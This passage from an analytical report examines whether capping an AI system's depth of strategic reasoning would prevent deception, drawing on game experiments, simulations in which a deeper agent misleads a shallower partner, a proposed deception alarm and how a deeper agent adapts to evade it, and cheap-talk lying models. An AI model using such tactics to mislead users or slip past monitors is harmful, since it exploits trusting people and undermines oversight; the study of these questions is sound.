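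Gill and Rosokha needed the students' stated beliefs because students reasoning at different depths can choose the same strategy. When cooperation pays poorly, a student may always defect because they expect others to choose at random, which is depth 1, or because they expect others to defect, which is depth 2. In the first game, 14.7 per cent of the students fitted only depth 1 and 20.1 per cent only depth 2. By the last game, the figures were 7.6 and 32.7 per cent. The others fitted both or neither, and Gill and Rosokha did not look for depth 0 or anything above 2, so their results don't establish the limit of people's reasoning. They do show the same group reasoning more deeply with practice within a single experiment.

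### Better at stories than at games

People seem able to follow more layers of belief in a story than they use in a game. In a typical story test, people read about several characters and then answer questions about what one of them thinks another wants or believes. Street cites evidence that most adults can follow about five layers, or depth 5. Arad and Rubinstein give a lower limit, drawing on a 1998 study by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall. They write that most people cannot understand a sentence with four nested thoughts, which depth 4 would require, though nearly everyone can understand one with fewer. Most players in guessing games show fewer than three.

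Memory limits don't explain the gap, since they should make the 11–20 game easier than the reading task. As Arad and Rubinstein point out, a player in the game needs to remember only the last number reached, while a reader has to hold the whole nested sentence in mind.

A more likely reason is that the two tasks reward different things. Readers get another answer right for each further layer they understand, but players do best by staying one step ahead of the others. Arad and Rubinstein infer that players stop at three steps because they don't expect anyone else to go beyond two. This can't be the whole explanation, since many of the students in Taiwan reasoned only a few steps even against perfectly rational computers.

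It may also matter that story questions state the nested belief, so people only have to judge whether it is correct, while players in a game have to think of it unprompted. People who are being manipulated have to do the same, because no one asks them what the seller thinks they expect. For setting a cap, the lower scores from games are probably the safer guide to how people behave when they are off their guard.

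### Which number, and for whom

If a regulator has to pick a number anyway, the experiments give very different estimates of how many people would reason less deeply than the capped system. The table takes every choice or estimated level at face value, so it counts the guessers in the 11–20 game as deep thinkers, and its figures for that game are too low.

| Experiment | Below a cap of 2 | Below a cap of 3 |
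|---|---|---|
| 11–20, basic game | 18% | 48% |
| 11–20, variant where 20 can win the bonus | 60% | 82% |
| Undercutting games (Georganas and colleagues) | 33% | 59% |
| Guessing games (Georganas and colleagues) | 52% | 62% |
| Ring games (Kneeland) | 29% | 56% |

The two rows for the 11–20 game come from the same classes, and the two for Georganas and colleagues come from the same people. Under a cap of 2, between a fifth and three fifths of players would still face a system that reasons more deeply than they do, which the cap is supposed to prevent. Under a cap of 3, about half or more would face such a system in every experiment. Only a cap of 1, which stops the system from considering what anyone expects, leaves few players below the cap.

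The people below the cap would not be a random selection. Chen and colleagues gave students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and students reasoned 0.3 to 0.6 levels deeper against computers for each puzzle they solved. In Gill and Rosokha's data, among students who clearly fitted one depth or the other, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at depth 2. A cap at the average would therefore do least for people who find this kind of reasoning hard, and for people new to the situation. Most of these experiments also used university students. If less educated groups reason less deeply, as the averages from Camerer and colleagues suggest, the shares in the table are too low for the general public.

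A relative cap would need a test of each user's depth, and a short test may not be reliable. In the Taiwanese experiment, 73 students reached exactly the second order in ring games against computers. A cap of depth 2 based on that result would have been too high for most of them, because 70 per cent reached only a lower order when they moved on to guessing games.

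## Deception by an agent one level deeper than its target

An agent that reasons more deeply than a person harms that person only if it can use the extra depth to its own advantage. The best evidence that it can is a set of simulations that Alon and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2026. Their agents mislead partners who reason one step less deeply, and keep much more of the money than those partners expect.

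### Why a shallow agent cannot model a deeper one

The imbalance comes from the way interactive POMDPs nest beliefs. An agent's model of its partner always sits one level below the agent itself, a rule that *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives in one line:

IS(l) = S × M(l−1)

IS(l) is the set of situations that an agent at level l considers possible. S again stands for states of the physical world, and M for models of the other agent. At level 0, which corresponds to depth 1, there is only S.

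An agent at depth 2 considers only hypotheses in which its partner is at depth 1 or lower. Observing the partner for longer doesn't help, because Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. If all of them are wrong, more evidence may just make the agent surer of a wrong one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warned that their agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent for this reason.

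Alon and colleagues call the imbalance "rooted in logic". An agent that could model every possible opponent would also have to model opponents who are modelling it, and this self-reference leads to contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes one discovered by Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If Ann does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she takes him to assume is true, so she must think that he is right. If she doesn't, she must think that he is wrong. Brandenburger and Keisler used this puzzle to prove that no model of a game can include every belief about the players that can be expressed in the model's own logical language.

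The proof rules out a complete catalogue of beliefs but still allows one more level. According to the same encyclopedia entry, when beliefs are ordinary probabilities, mathematicians have constructed a single model that contains all the others. An agent at depth 2 could also, logically, add depth-2 partners to its list and become an agent at depth 3. The simulated agents can't do this because the programmer fixed their depth in advance. People can sometimes add a level, as the students in Barcelona did when Alaoui and Penta raised the stakes. A person whom a deeper system could fool might therefore see through it later, if something gives them a reason to think harder.

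### A generous first offer

The main simulation uses the 12-round ultimatum game described earlier, in which a receiver can drive up a sender's offers by refusing them. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it in multiples of a tenth.

The receiver is at depth 1 and knows of three kinds of sender, all at depth 0. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy, one settling for no less than a tenth share and the other for no less than half. The receiver benefits from refusing the greedy senders, which it can recognise by their low first offers. Its best reply to a random sender is to accept any offer, because refusing doesn't affect the next one.

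Alon and colleagues then introduce a greedy sender at depth 2, which can work through the receiver's whole calculation in advance. It finds that it will do best if the receiver thinks its offers are random, so it opens with a fairly high offer. The greedy senders on the receiver's list would hardly ever do this, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to offer a little as a lot, so the low offers look like bad luck. The receiver keeps its false belief for all 12 rounds.

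The sender loses some money in the first round by using this trick, but later gains many times that amount. On average, the sender that insists on at least a tenth keeps 40 per cent more than the receiver expects, and the one that insists on half keeps 70 per cent more.

The set-up favours the deceiver in several ways. The sender knows exactly which kinds of sender the receiver considers possible and how much noise there is in the receiver's choices, while the receiver is certain that its list is complete. The deceiver also needs a kind of sender worth impersonating. Alon and colleagues point out that the trick would work without random senders, but only if the receiver treated some other kind of sender better than it would treat the deceiver's true kind. The deeper sender also plans for the whole game, while the simple greedy ones consider only the current round, so depth isn't the only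 difference between them. An AI system talking to a stranger would have nothing like the sender's exact knowledge of the receiver, although it might have seen how millions of other people respond.

### Each level exploits the one below

The receiver fooled by this trick is only at depth 1, but it also meets Alon and colleagues' definition of a deceiver when it haggles with a simple greedy sender at depth 0.

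The second game adds one more level of modelling. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the row player wins the number in that cell from the column player. The table has two versions, A and B, and only the row player knows which is in use. They play 12 rounds, and neither sees any winnings until the end.

| Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
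| Version A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Version A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Version B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Version B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player at depth 0 treats the column player's choices as random. In version A, the top row then has an average payoff of 2 and the bottom row two thirds, so the row player plays top. In version B, it plays bottom. A column player at depth 1 can work out the version from the row player's choice, and picks the column where it loses nothing, which is the middle one in A and the left one in B.

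A row player at depth 2 exploits that inference. In version A it starts by playing bottom, as if the version were B. The column player moves to the left column, where it expects to lose nothing, but loses 4 a round. The gap between the two players' rewards averages 7 points.

The bluff works against a column player at depth 1, but one at depth 3 expects it and picks the right column, where a row player who plays bottom in version A loses 2. The row player can't model a partner who expects the bluff, so it attributes these choices to random error and keeps losing.

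In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found a similar escalation between simulated buyers and sellers. Buyers hide what they want by showing interest in the item they like less, and suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret or ignore what buyers do. Once sellers ignore buyers' behaviour, honest buyers can't use it to signal their preferences either.

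This suggests that an agent's depth relative to its partner matters more than its absolute depth, which favours a relative cap over an absolute one. But it doesn't show that a relative cap would work. The two agents differ in depth in every pairing that Alon and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, whereas a relative cap would make them equal. Two equals in a level-k model underestimate each other, so each may try a trick that the other doesn't expect, and the one with better information could still do better. Researchers also don't know how an agent should adjust its depth to a partner it has just met. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon's 2026 summary of this line of research, lists this as an unsolved problem.

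### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions, which they call axioms:

1. Incentive compatibility. The deceiver expects to gain at least as much by deceiving as by doing anything else.
2. Epistemic manipulation. For some part of the game, the victim thinks a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
3. Behavioural causality. The false belief leads the victim to do something that costs the victim and benefits the deceiver.
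4. Cognitive dominance. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, which keeps the victim from noticing.

The condition about incentives excludes falsehoods that don't serve the agent's goals. A chatbot does not deceive people in this sense if it misleads them out of a habit it picked up in training when honesty would have served its goals better, though the people it misleads are no better off for that.

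Taken literally, the condition about beliefs is too easy to meet. A shallower agent always has a false view of a deeper one, because the true account isn't among the possibilities it considers, so even an honest deep agent would meet the condition. Alon and colleagues notice this and instead apply the condition to beliefs about things the victim can represent, such as whether the sender is greedy or random.

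For the third condition, they would like to compare what the victim earned with what it would have earned if it had been deep enough to see through the trick. The victim can't calculate that, so they use a substitute:

estimated regret = reward received − reward expected

A negative number suggests that somebody has deceived the victim, but bad luck or excessive optimism would also produce one. The measure can also miss deception, because a swindler who first persuades the victim to expect very little leaves no shortfall.

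The fourth condition matters most for a depth cap because it makes the claim that deception requires greater depth true by definition. Other definitions omit this condition. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, someone lies when they say what they believe to be false and intend another person to believe it. *Readable Minds* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, counts it as deception when a player raises with a weak hand no matter who the opponent is, and classifies bluffs that rely on a prediction about the opponent separately. Under the fourth condition, neither kind of bluff is deception unless the bluffer also reasons more deeply than the opponent.

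Alon and colleagues include greater depth as a condition because a lasting deception has to go unnoticed. But a deception can go unnoticed without it. A car dealer can hide a worn gearbox from a buyer who reasons just as deeply, because the buyer can't see inside the gearbox. Greater depth also doesn't guarantee that a deception goes unnoticed, since the remedy that Alon and colleagues propose lets a shallower agent notice that something is wrong.

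Alon and colleagues take a broader view of manipulation in their appendix. They describe a trickster who lowers a coin into a vending machine on a rod, collects a can of soda and pulls the coin back out. The trick would fail if the machine compared the number of coins with the number of cans. They conclude that a manipulator must avoid detection, and can do so by exploiting the victim's limited computing resources or by learning faster than the victim. A manipulator that relies on faster learning may need no depth, in which case a cap wouldn't stop it.

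The simulations give good evidence that one extra level of modelling is enough for deception when the deceiver knows its victim well, but no evidence that the extra level is necessary.

### An alarm for the weaker party

Alon and colleagues propose a remedy that protects the shallower agent and leaves the deeper one unchanged. They compare the deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony by looking like an ant. The guards can't see through the disguise, but they could notice that the newcomer eats and never works. Similarly, the shallower agent can notice that its partner doesn't behave like anyone it knows, without understanding what its partner is trying to do. Alon and colleagues call their version of this alarm the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph.

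After every round, the alarm compares the partner with each kind of partner on the receiver's list, using two checks. One tests whether the partner's behaviour is typical of that kind. If that kind of partner's moves don't depend on what happened before, the alarm compares how often each move occurs with the expected frequency. If they do, the receiver simulates 200 games against that kind of partner and compresses each record with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a sender that claims to be random but offers a tenth every time produces a record that shrinks more than a random sender's would.

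In the other check, the receiver compares its total earnings so far with what it would have earned in the simulated games. In both checks, a setting determines how far a partner may stray from the middle of the simulated range. A setting of 0.1 accepts anything between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and a setting of 0.3 accepts only what lies between the 30th and 70th.

The receiver permanently rules out any kind of partner that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every kind, it stops trying to understand its partner and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, so both sides get nothing. In the table game, it picks the row whose worst result is least bad. For the row player at depth 2 in version A, that is the top row, which it would also pick in honest play. The deeper column player then settles for the column where it loses nothing,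 and both end up with zero.

Refusing all further offers hurts the receiver too, but the threat is meant to make refusal unnecessary. A deeper sender can predict when the alarm will go off and has a reason to avoid it. The protection therefore depends on the manipulator foreseeing the consequences. A cruder manipulator that doesn't model the receiver would not be deterred, so it would set off the alarm and both would lose money.

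People do something similar. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, studied 93 pairs of people playing the ten-round trust game described earlier. In one pair, the partner returned little in the third round and the investor sent nothing in the fourth, and this happened again in rounds six and seven. An earlier model without anger predicted these complete stops in only 11 and 13.5 per cent of its simulated runs. The researchers therefore added "irritation", a state in which a player reasons less deeply and may refuse to cooperate at all. But the human investor was more forgiving than the simulated receiver, and began investing again after a generous repayment in round eight.

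### What the alarm achieves and what it costs

With the behaviour check set to 0.1 and the money check to 0.3, the alarm cuts the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. This makes the outcome more equal but doesn't necessarily make the receiver richer. Suppose a sender would have taken 9 units and left the receiver 1, but the alarm ends the game early, with the sender on 2.5 units and the receiver on 0.5. The ratio falls from 9 to 5, a cut of 44 per cent, but the receiver gets half as much as it would have without the alarm.

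Something like this happened in many simulations. Alon and colleagues use 0.1 per round as the "sucker payoff", what a receiver gets if it lets itself be exploited. Against the deceiver that insists on keeping a tenth, the receiver earned more than this under most combinations of settings, and twice as much under one. Against the deceiver that insists on half, the receiver ended up with less than the sucker payoff unless both settings were at 0.1, because the sender soon set off the alarm. The sender also lost a great deal. Alon and colleagues see this as successful deterrence, since such a sender would rather not play against a receiver with an alarm. This is of some help to a receiver who can find another partner.

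The alarm also goes off when nobody is cheating. A truly random sender sets it off in somewhat less than half of games when both settings are 0.1, and in nearly all games when the settings are strict. Much of this happens because a partner who falls outside the limits once has failed for good, and if the limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, about a fifth of honest partners fall outside them at any given moment.

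Even with low settings, these false alarms reduce the receiver's average reward with a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. This loss is as large as the alarm's largest gain against the less demanding deceiver. On these figures, the alarm makes up for this loss only if the receiver meets such deceivers at least as often as it meets honest random senders.

One problem is that the alarm treats everything unexpected as an attack. It can go off when a partner is unexpectedly generous, or reasons less deeply than the receiver assumed. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that a player who sees a surprising move has to decide whether it was an isolated mistake or reveals something about the other's plans, but the alarm goes off without distinguishing the two. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing its yes-or-no output with a degree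 of confidence, which would allow a milder response to a weak suspicion. Extra depth would not reliably prevent false suspicion either. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes overly cautious agents that see trickery in a sincere partner because they read too much strategy into its behaviour.

A deeper sender also adapts to the alarm. It still poses as random, but it varies its offers enough that the record doesn't compress too much, and gives away enough to keep the receiver's total within the limits. If it would lose more than it gains by staying within the limits, it lets the alarm go off. In an earlier version of the paper, Alon and colleagues concede that the defence is "just another opponent structure" for a deeper agent to manipulate.

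But a better disguise costs the sender more money. A sender that imitated a random one perfectly would have to give away half the money on average, and the receiver would have little reason to object. This is the best feature of the approach, and it holds even if the receiver doesn't know how deeply the sender reasons, as long as the receiver can see what it has been paid.

### From twelve offers to a conversation

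Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar alarm could monitor a language model's output. If someone used the model to influence people's beliefs, the alarm might detect that the model's answers were unusual for the context, and the operator could then block that person. The researchers haven't built such a system, and making it work in conversation would require supplying several things that the game already provides.

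The alarm would probably have to be a separate program. People can't simulate 200 conversations in their heads, and according to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* they are generally poor at detecting deception. The program wouldn't need to reason more deeply than the AI it monitored, which is an advantage over trying to match the AI step for step. But it would need a description of honest behaviour. In the game, that description is a list of three simple senders and 11 possible offers, whereas an honest assistant can answer the same question in countless ways.

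The assistant's past answers would be a poor standard of honesty. If it has always steered people towards its developer's products, doing so is typical and won't set off the alarm. Answers from other developers' assistants might be a better comparison, or the same assistant's answers when it has nothing to gain.

Another approach is to look for known tricks. *AVCORP* (2026) labels utterances using a list of 37 tactics drawn from theories of deception. This approach needs no model of normal behaviour, but it may miss tricks that aren't on the list. Language models have not been reliable judges of deception. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which language-model agents playing Werewolf, a party game about hidden identities, correctly judged whether other players were being deceptive only about 52 per cent of the time. Today's models may do better, and the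 evaluation relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest.

The check on money would be even harder to use outside the simulations, where it set off the alarm more often than the check on behaviour did. It relies on the receiver counting its earnings after every round. Someone who asks an assistant which pension to choose may not find out for 20 years whether the advice was good, and even then won't know what better advice would have earned. The check might work for repeated purchases, where a program could compare the prices a person paid with those that others paid.

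False alarms would also be much more common than true ones if most conversations are honest. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, and the alarm catches all of these but also goes off in 40 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag about 41 conversations in every hundred, 40 of them honest, and most people would soon switch it off.

Finally, the threat to leave has to matter to the manipulator. Losing a user hurts a company that depends on subscriptions, and perhaps an AI system that was rewarded in training for keeping users talking. It matters little to a system that needs only one signature or bank transfer. The threat is also not very credible from someone who relies on the assistant for work or companionship, because they may have more to lose by leaving than the system does.

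## Lying that takes a single step of reasoning

The simulated sender in the ultimatum game fools the receiver by working through the receiver's whole calculation in advance. Many lies are simpler. A tenant who falsely tells the landlord that the rent is on its way only has to predict that the landlord will believe it, which takes one step of reasoning. If one step is enough, a system with a depth cap of 1 can still lie, even to people who reason as deeply as it does.

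### Why opponents should ignore each other's messages

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself change either player's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Suppose two players are complete opponents, so that one wins whatever the other loses. If the sender's messages helped the receiver, they would hurt the sender, who would do better to make them uninformative. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore ignores the messages and isn't fooled. But real opponents do lie to each other, often successfully.

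In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) explains such lies with a model based on the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy. They put a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais, and then landed in Normandy. Faking an army costs so little that Crawford treats it as cheap talk. Crawford (2019) admits in *Deceived while Rational?* that the real history was much more complicated.

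In the model, the sender first announces "Calais" or "Normandy". The sender then chooses where to attack, and at the same moment the receiver chooses where to defend. An attack on a defended place wins nothing. An attack on undefended Normandy wins 1, and an attack on undefended Calais wins a larger amount, a, because Calais is easier to attack. The receiver loses whatever the sender wins. If a is 1.5, the sender's winnings are:

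| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the announcement makes no difference. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), which is 0.4, and the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability. The sender then wins 0.6 on average whether it attacks Calais (0.4 × 1.5) or Normandy (0.6 × 1).

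### One step is enough

Crawford then adds players who reason in steps. At level 0, senders tell the truth and receivers believe what they hear. Crawford starts there on the grounds that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out its literal meaning and only then think about the other side's motives. Players at higher levels choose best responses to players at lower levels. "Inverting" a message means assuming the opposite is true.

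| Depth | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes |
| 1 | Lies, expecting belief | Believes, expecting the truth |
| 2 | Lies, expecting belief | Inverts, expecting a lie |
| 3 | Tells the truth, expecting inversion | Inverts, expecting a lie |
| 4 | Tells the truth, expecting inversion | Believes, expecting the truth |

At depth 5 senders lie again, and the pattern repeats. (Crawford's 2001 numbering gives each receiver the number of the sender that the receiver expects, so the first inverter there is at level 1. By 2019, Crawford was counting as in this table.)

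All these senders attack Calais, because a win there is worth more and each of the tricksters expects the trick to work. A liar announces Normandy and attacks Calais. The liar wins 1.5, two and a half times the equilibrium amount, against a believer, who defends Normandy, and nothing against an inverter, who defends Calais. The liar wins 0.6 on average, the same as an honest sender would, against a receiver who ignores messages and plays the equilibrium strategy. If every receiver either believes or inverts, the liar wins more than the equilibrium amount on average when more than 40 per cent of them believe.

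The liar doesn't have to reason more deeply than the victim. A receiver at depth 1 expects the truth and believes the message, so a depth-1 liar wins 1.5 from it. Each underestimates the other, but only the receiver loses as a result. A relative cap that limited a system to its user's depth would allow this lie. Alon and colleagues wouldn't call it deception, because they require the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim, but the receiver still loses 1.5 by believing something false.

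### Deceiving with the truth

The table also shows that senders at depths 3 and 4 tell the truth in order to mislead, so deeper senders don't always say more false things.

General Kongming's campfires on the Huarong Road are an example of this. Other things being equal, both Kongming and Cao Cao would prefer the main road, which is much easier to travel. In the novel, Cao Cao relies on a military text that recommends a show of force "where you are weak", and Kongming relies on the tactic of letting strong points look strong. Crawford uses this reasoning to put Cao Cao at depth 2 and Kongming at depth 3.

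A cap of 2 would prevent Kongming's trick, which depends on expecting the other side to expect a lie. But a sender at depth 2 can still tell an ordinary lie, which works just as well against a believer. Checking whether a system's statements are true could catch the ordinary lie, but not Kongming's campfires.

### When sophisticated players protect everyone

Crawford's model also includes sophisticated players. They know how common each type of player is, but not which type they are facing. They choose the best response to the whole population, including other sophisticated players.

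Suppose that 50 per cent of receivers are believers, 10 per cent are inverters and 40 per cent are sophisticated. If sophisticated senders are not too common, they announce Calais and attack Normandy, as the Allies did. Believers and sophisticated receivers both defend Calais, so the sender wins 1 from each of them and averages 0.9. A depth-1 liar in the same population wins 1.5 from each believer and nothing from anyone else, averaging 0.75. A truth-teller wins only from the inverters and averages 0.15. Most of the gain from deception therefore comes from the first step of reasoning, and full sophistication adds only another 0.15.

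Sophisticated receivers fall for this because they defend Calais whatever the message. Truth-tellers and liars all attack there, and losing 1 to the occasional sophisticated sender is better than losing 1.5 to everyone else. Crawford considers this outcome plausible. When a = 1.4 and there are three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller, the outcome requires believers to be less than 58 per cent of receivers and sophisticated senders to be less than 26 per cent of senders.

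Things change when sophisticated players are common in both roles. Sophisticated senders then vary their announcements and their attacks so that neither message is any guide to what will happen. If a is 1.5, 40 per cent of attacks must fall on Calais after either announcement. Since truth-tellers and liars always attack Calais, at least 60 per cent of the senders of each message have to be sophisticated. Similarly, 40 per cent of receivers must defend Normandy after either announcement, so neither believers nor inverters can make up more than 40 per cent of receivers. If both conditions hold, every type of sender wins 0.6 on average and every type of receiver loses 0.6. Believers do no worse than anyone else. (Crawford lists a weaker condition for senders, that the sophisticated ones outnumber truth-tellers by more than a to one, but this is enough to balance only one of the two messages.)

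Sophisticated players earn more than the others until the population reaches this point, so Crawford expects their numbers to grow until it gets there or nearly there. A depth cap on senders would work against this growth. A believer who meets only depth-1 liars loses 1.5 every time, compared with 0.6 in the protected population. In this model, limiting the senders' depth can make the most trusting people worse off.

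However, the protection works only because senders can't tell who is a believer. An AI system that had talked with the same person for months would probably know whether that person was one, and a sophisticated system that wanted to exploit them could then take the full 1.5. A population of clever senders is therefore not much of a safeguard either.

### How people lie and listen in the laboratory

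The interests of an AI assistant and its user rarely conflict completely. Most experiments on cheap talk involve a partial conflict of interest, like that of a stock analyst who wants clients to do well but also wants business from the companies being rated. The person sending the message usually exaggerates in these cases.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, studied this with students at UCLA. A computer picks 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and shows the number only to the sender, who then tells the receiver a number, true or false. The receiver picks a number from 1 to 9 and earns more the closer it is to the true number. The sender earns more the closer the receiver's pick is to the true number plus d, where d is the size of the conflict between their interests. Both players know d, and nobody plays the same partner twice.

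When d is 4, the conflict is so large that in equilibrium messages carry no information and the receiver always picks 5. In 580 rounds with this value, the correlation between the true number and the message was 0.39 instead of zero, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice was 0.54. Senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than in equilibrium, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication.

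It didn't stop lying from paying. Cai and Wang calculated what each kind of sender would earn, in points per round, against the receivers in their experiment:

| What the sender does | Depth | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 | 22.8 |
| Adds 4 to the true number, up to a maximum of 9 | 1 | 46.1 |
| Always says 9, expecting receivers to discount | 3 | 48.7 |
| Responds as well as possible to the actual receivers | – | 50.3 |

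Depth 2 is missing because a sender at that depth also expects to be believed, and so exaggerates by the same amount as a sender at depth 1. The first step of reasoning doubles a sender's earnings and yields about 85 per cent of the most a sender could gain by lying. This is good evidence that a liar needs very little depth to do well against real people.

A receiver who believed every message would have earned 58.2 points, compared with 71.6 for one who ignored them all. Students did not become noticeably more careful over 31 rounds, although they saw the true number after each one. Cai and Wang mention an earlier experiment in which receivers did become less gullible. But those players had 60 rounds, met the same partners repeatedly and saw a summary of how other pairs had played, which is more thorough feedback than chatbot users usually get.

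Excessive respect for experts doesn't seem to explain the trust. In another session, the sender's information was sometimes wrong, and both players knew it might be, but this had no clear effect on how much receivers relied on the messages.

Cai and Wang could assign 24 of the 32 students in one session to a type of sender. Two nearly always told the truth, eight exaggerated like a depth-1 liar, ten mostly said 9, and four were classed as sophisticated because they came closest to the best possible response. The last two groups overlap heavily, and counting every sender whose choices could fit the sophisticated type would raise its share to about 40 per cent of senders. That would still be too few to protect everyone in the D-Day game, though the two games are too different for an exact comparison.

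A model in which players judge each other correctly but make random errors in their choices also fits the figures fairly well, so reasoning in steps is not the only possible explanation.

### Watching senders' eyes

Choices alone can't show how a sender arrived at a lie, so Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded where senders at Caltech looked and how wide their pupils were. The game was similar, with true numbers from 1 to 5 and a conflict of 0, 1 or 2. Of the 17 senders in the main version, one was a truth-teller, four reasoned one step, 11 reasoned further and one fitted no type.

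A sender who takes one step should look mainly at two payoffs on the screen, the one for when the receiver chooses the true number and the one for when the receiver chooses the number the sender wants. The four one-step senders fitted this pattern better than the patterns for deeper reasoning, though three of them only slightly. This supports the view that they were reasoning one step ahead, but it isn't conclusive. The screen didn't state the size of the conflict, and comparing those two payoffs was also how a sender would work it out.

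Senders looked about five times longer at the payoffs for the true number than at those for each of the other numbers, although the receiver didn't know which number was true. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that senders did not fully put themselves in the receiver's place, but senders could profit from exaggerating without doing so.

Pupils widen with mental effort and with emotion. When there was a conflict of interest, senders' pupils in the 0.8 seconds after they chose a message were roughly 2 per cent larger for each unit of exaggeration. That could reflect guilt, but when the conflict was largest, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 against 0.71 for those who looked less. Wang and colleagues therefore think that guilt can't be the whole explanation and that working out a lie takes effort.

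This effort shows in the sender's eye movements, which a receiver could use to judge the true number. When the conflict was largest, receivers misjudged the number 78 per cent of the time, while a statistical model that combined the message with the sender's eye movements was wrong 38 per cent of the time. A chatbot has no eye movements, so people reading its answers can't use this cue.

The basic findings have held up in other settings. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among students in Taiwan, though behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler three-number version of the game. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that exaggeration and overcommunication persist when people write messages in their own words, which makes the results more relevant to chatbots.

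### How low the cap would have to be

The claim that lying starts at depth 1 depends on the anchor, which is the assumed behaviour of level-0 players. In most games, researchers assume that these players choose at random. With cheap talk, that assumption would remove lying from the model. A receiver who expects random messages ignores them, a sender who expects to be ignored gains nothing by lying, and further steps of reasoning don't change this. Cai and Wang rejected a random anchor for a related reason. When the conflict of interest is large, the sender already sends random messages in equilibrium.

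If level-0 receivers were so suspicious that they believed the opposite of whatever they were told, a sender at depth 1 would deceive them by telling the truth, which would still take one step of reasoning.

One could also assume only that level-0 senders are honest, and treat the receiver's belief as a response to that honesty. Belief would then take one step of reasoning and lying two, so a cap of 1 would prevent lying. But a sender can expect people to believe what they hear without working out why, because anyone who has dealt with people for a while has often seen it happen.

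The evidence for a trusting anchor is moderately good. Two of the UCLA students almost always told the truth as senders and mostly believed what they heard as receivers. At Caltech, when sender and receiver had the same interests, messages were nearly always true and receivers nearly always acted on them. Trust is a sensible habit when both sides have the same interests, and most people's experience with an assistant that usually answers correctly probably encourages it.

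If listeners start out trusting, only a cap of 0 rules out lying. A system at depth 0 doesn't predict what anyone will do with its answer, so it can't choose a false answer in order to deceive someone. A cap of 1 looked safest in the guessing games because few people reason less deeply than that, but a system under that cap could still tell a trusting customer that a worthless policy covers flood damage.

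## Influence learned without modelling beliefs

Even a system at depth 0 may learn to say false things if doing so is rewarded. It needs only a record of its actions and the rewards that followed. This is model-free learning, which means learning from feedback alone which actions lead to reward, without representing why others respond as they do.

### Ten running averages

The 11–20 game, with its bonus for asking one shekel less than the other player, shows how far such learning can go. If f(x + 1) is the share of people who request x + 1 shekels, the average payoff from requesting x is

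x + 20 × f(x + 1)

The choices of the 108 students who played Arad and Rubinstein's basic game give these averages:

| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students one shekel higher (%) | – | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Average payoff | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 11.0 |

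Now suppose that a program plays the game over and over against strangers who choose as these students did. It doesn't know the rules and never sees what the other player requested. It only keeps a running average of what each of the ten requests has earned. After the n-th time it makes a request, and receives a payoff of r, it calculates

new average = old average + (r − old average) / n

In nine rounds out of ten, the program makes the request with the highest average payoff so far, and in the tenth it picks at random. The random picks mean it never stops trying any request, so by the law of large numbers each average approaches the payoff in the table. Eventually 17 keeps the highest average, and the program requests it in 91 per cent of rounds.

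The program has only ten numbers, none of which describes a person, but anyone watching would take it for a depth-3 player. Its apparent depth depends on the people it plays against, so in the variant where 20 can also win the bonus, the same program would settle on 18 and look like a depth-2 player.

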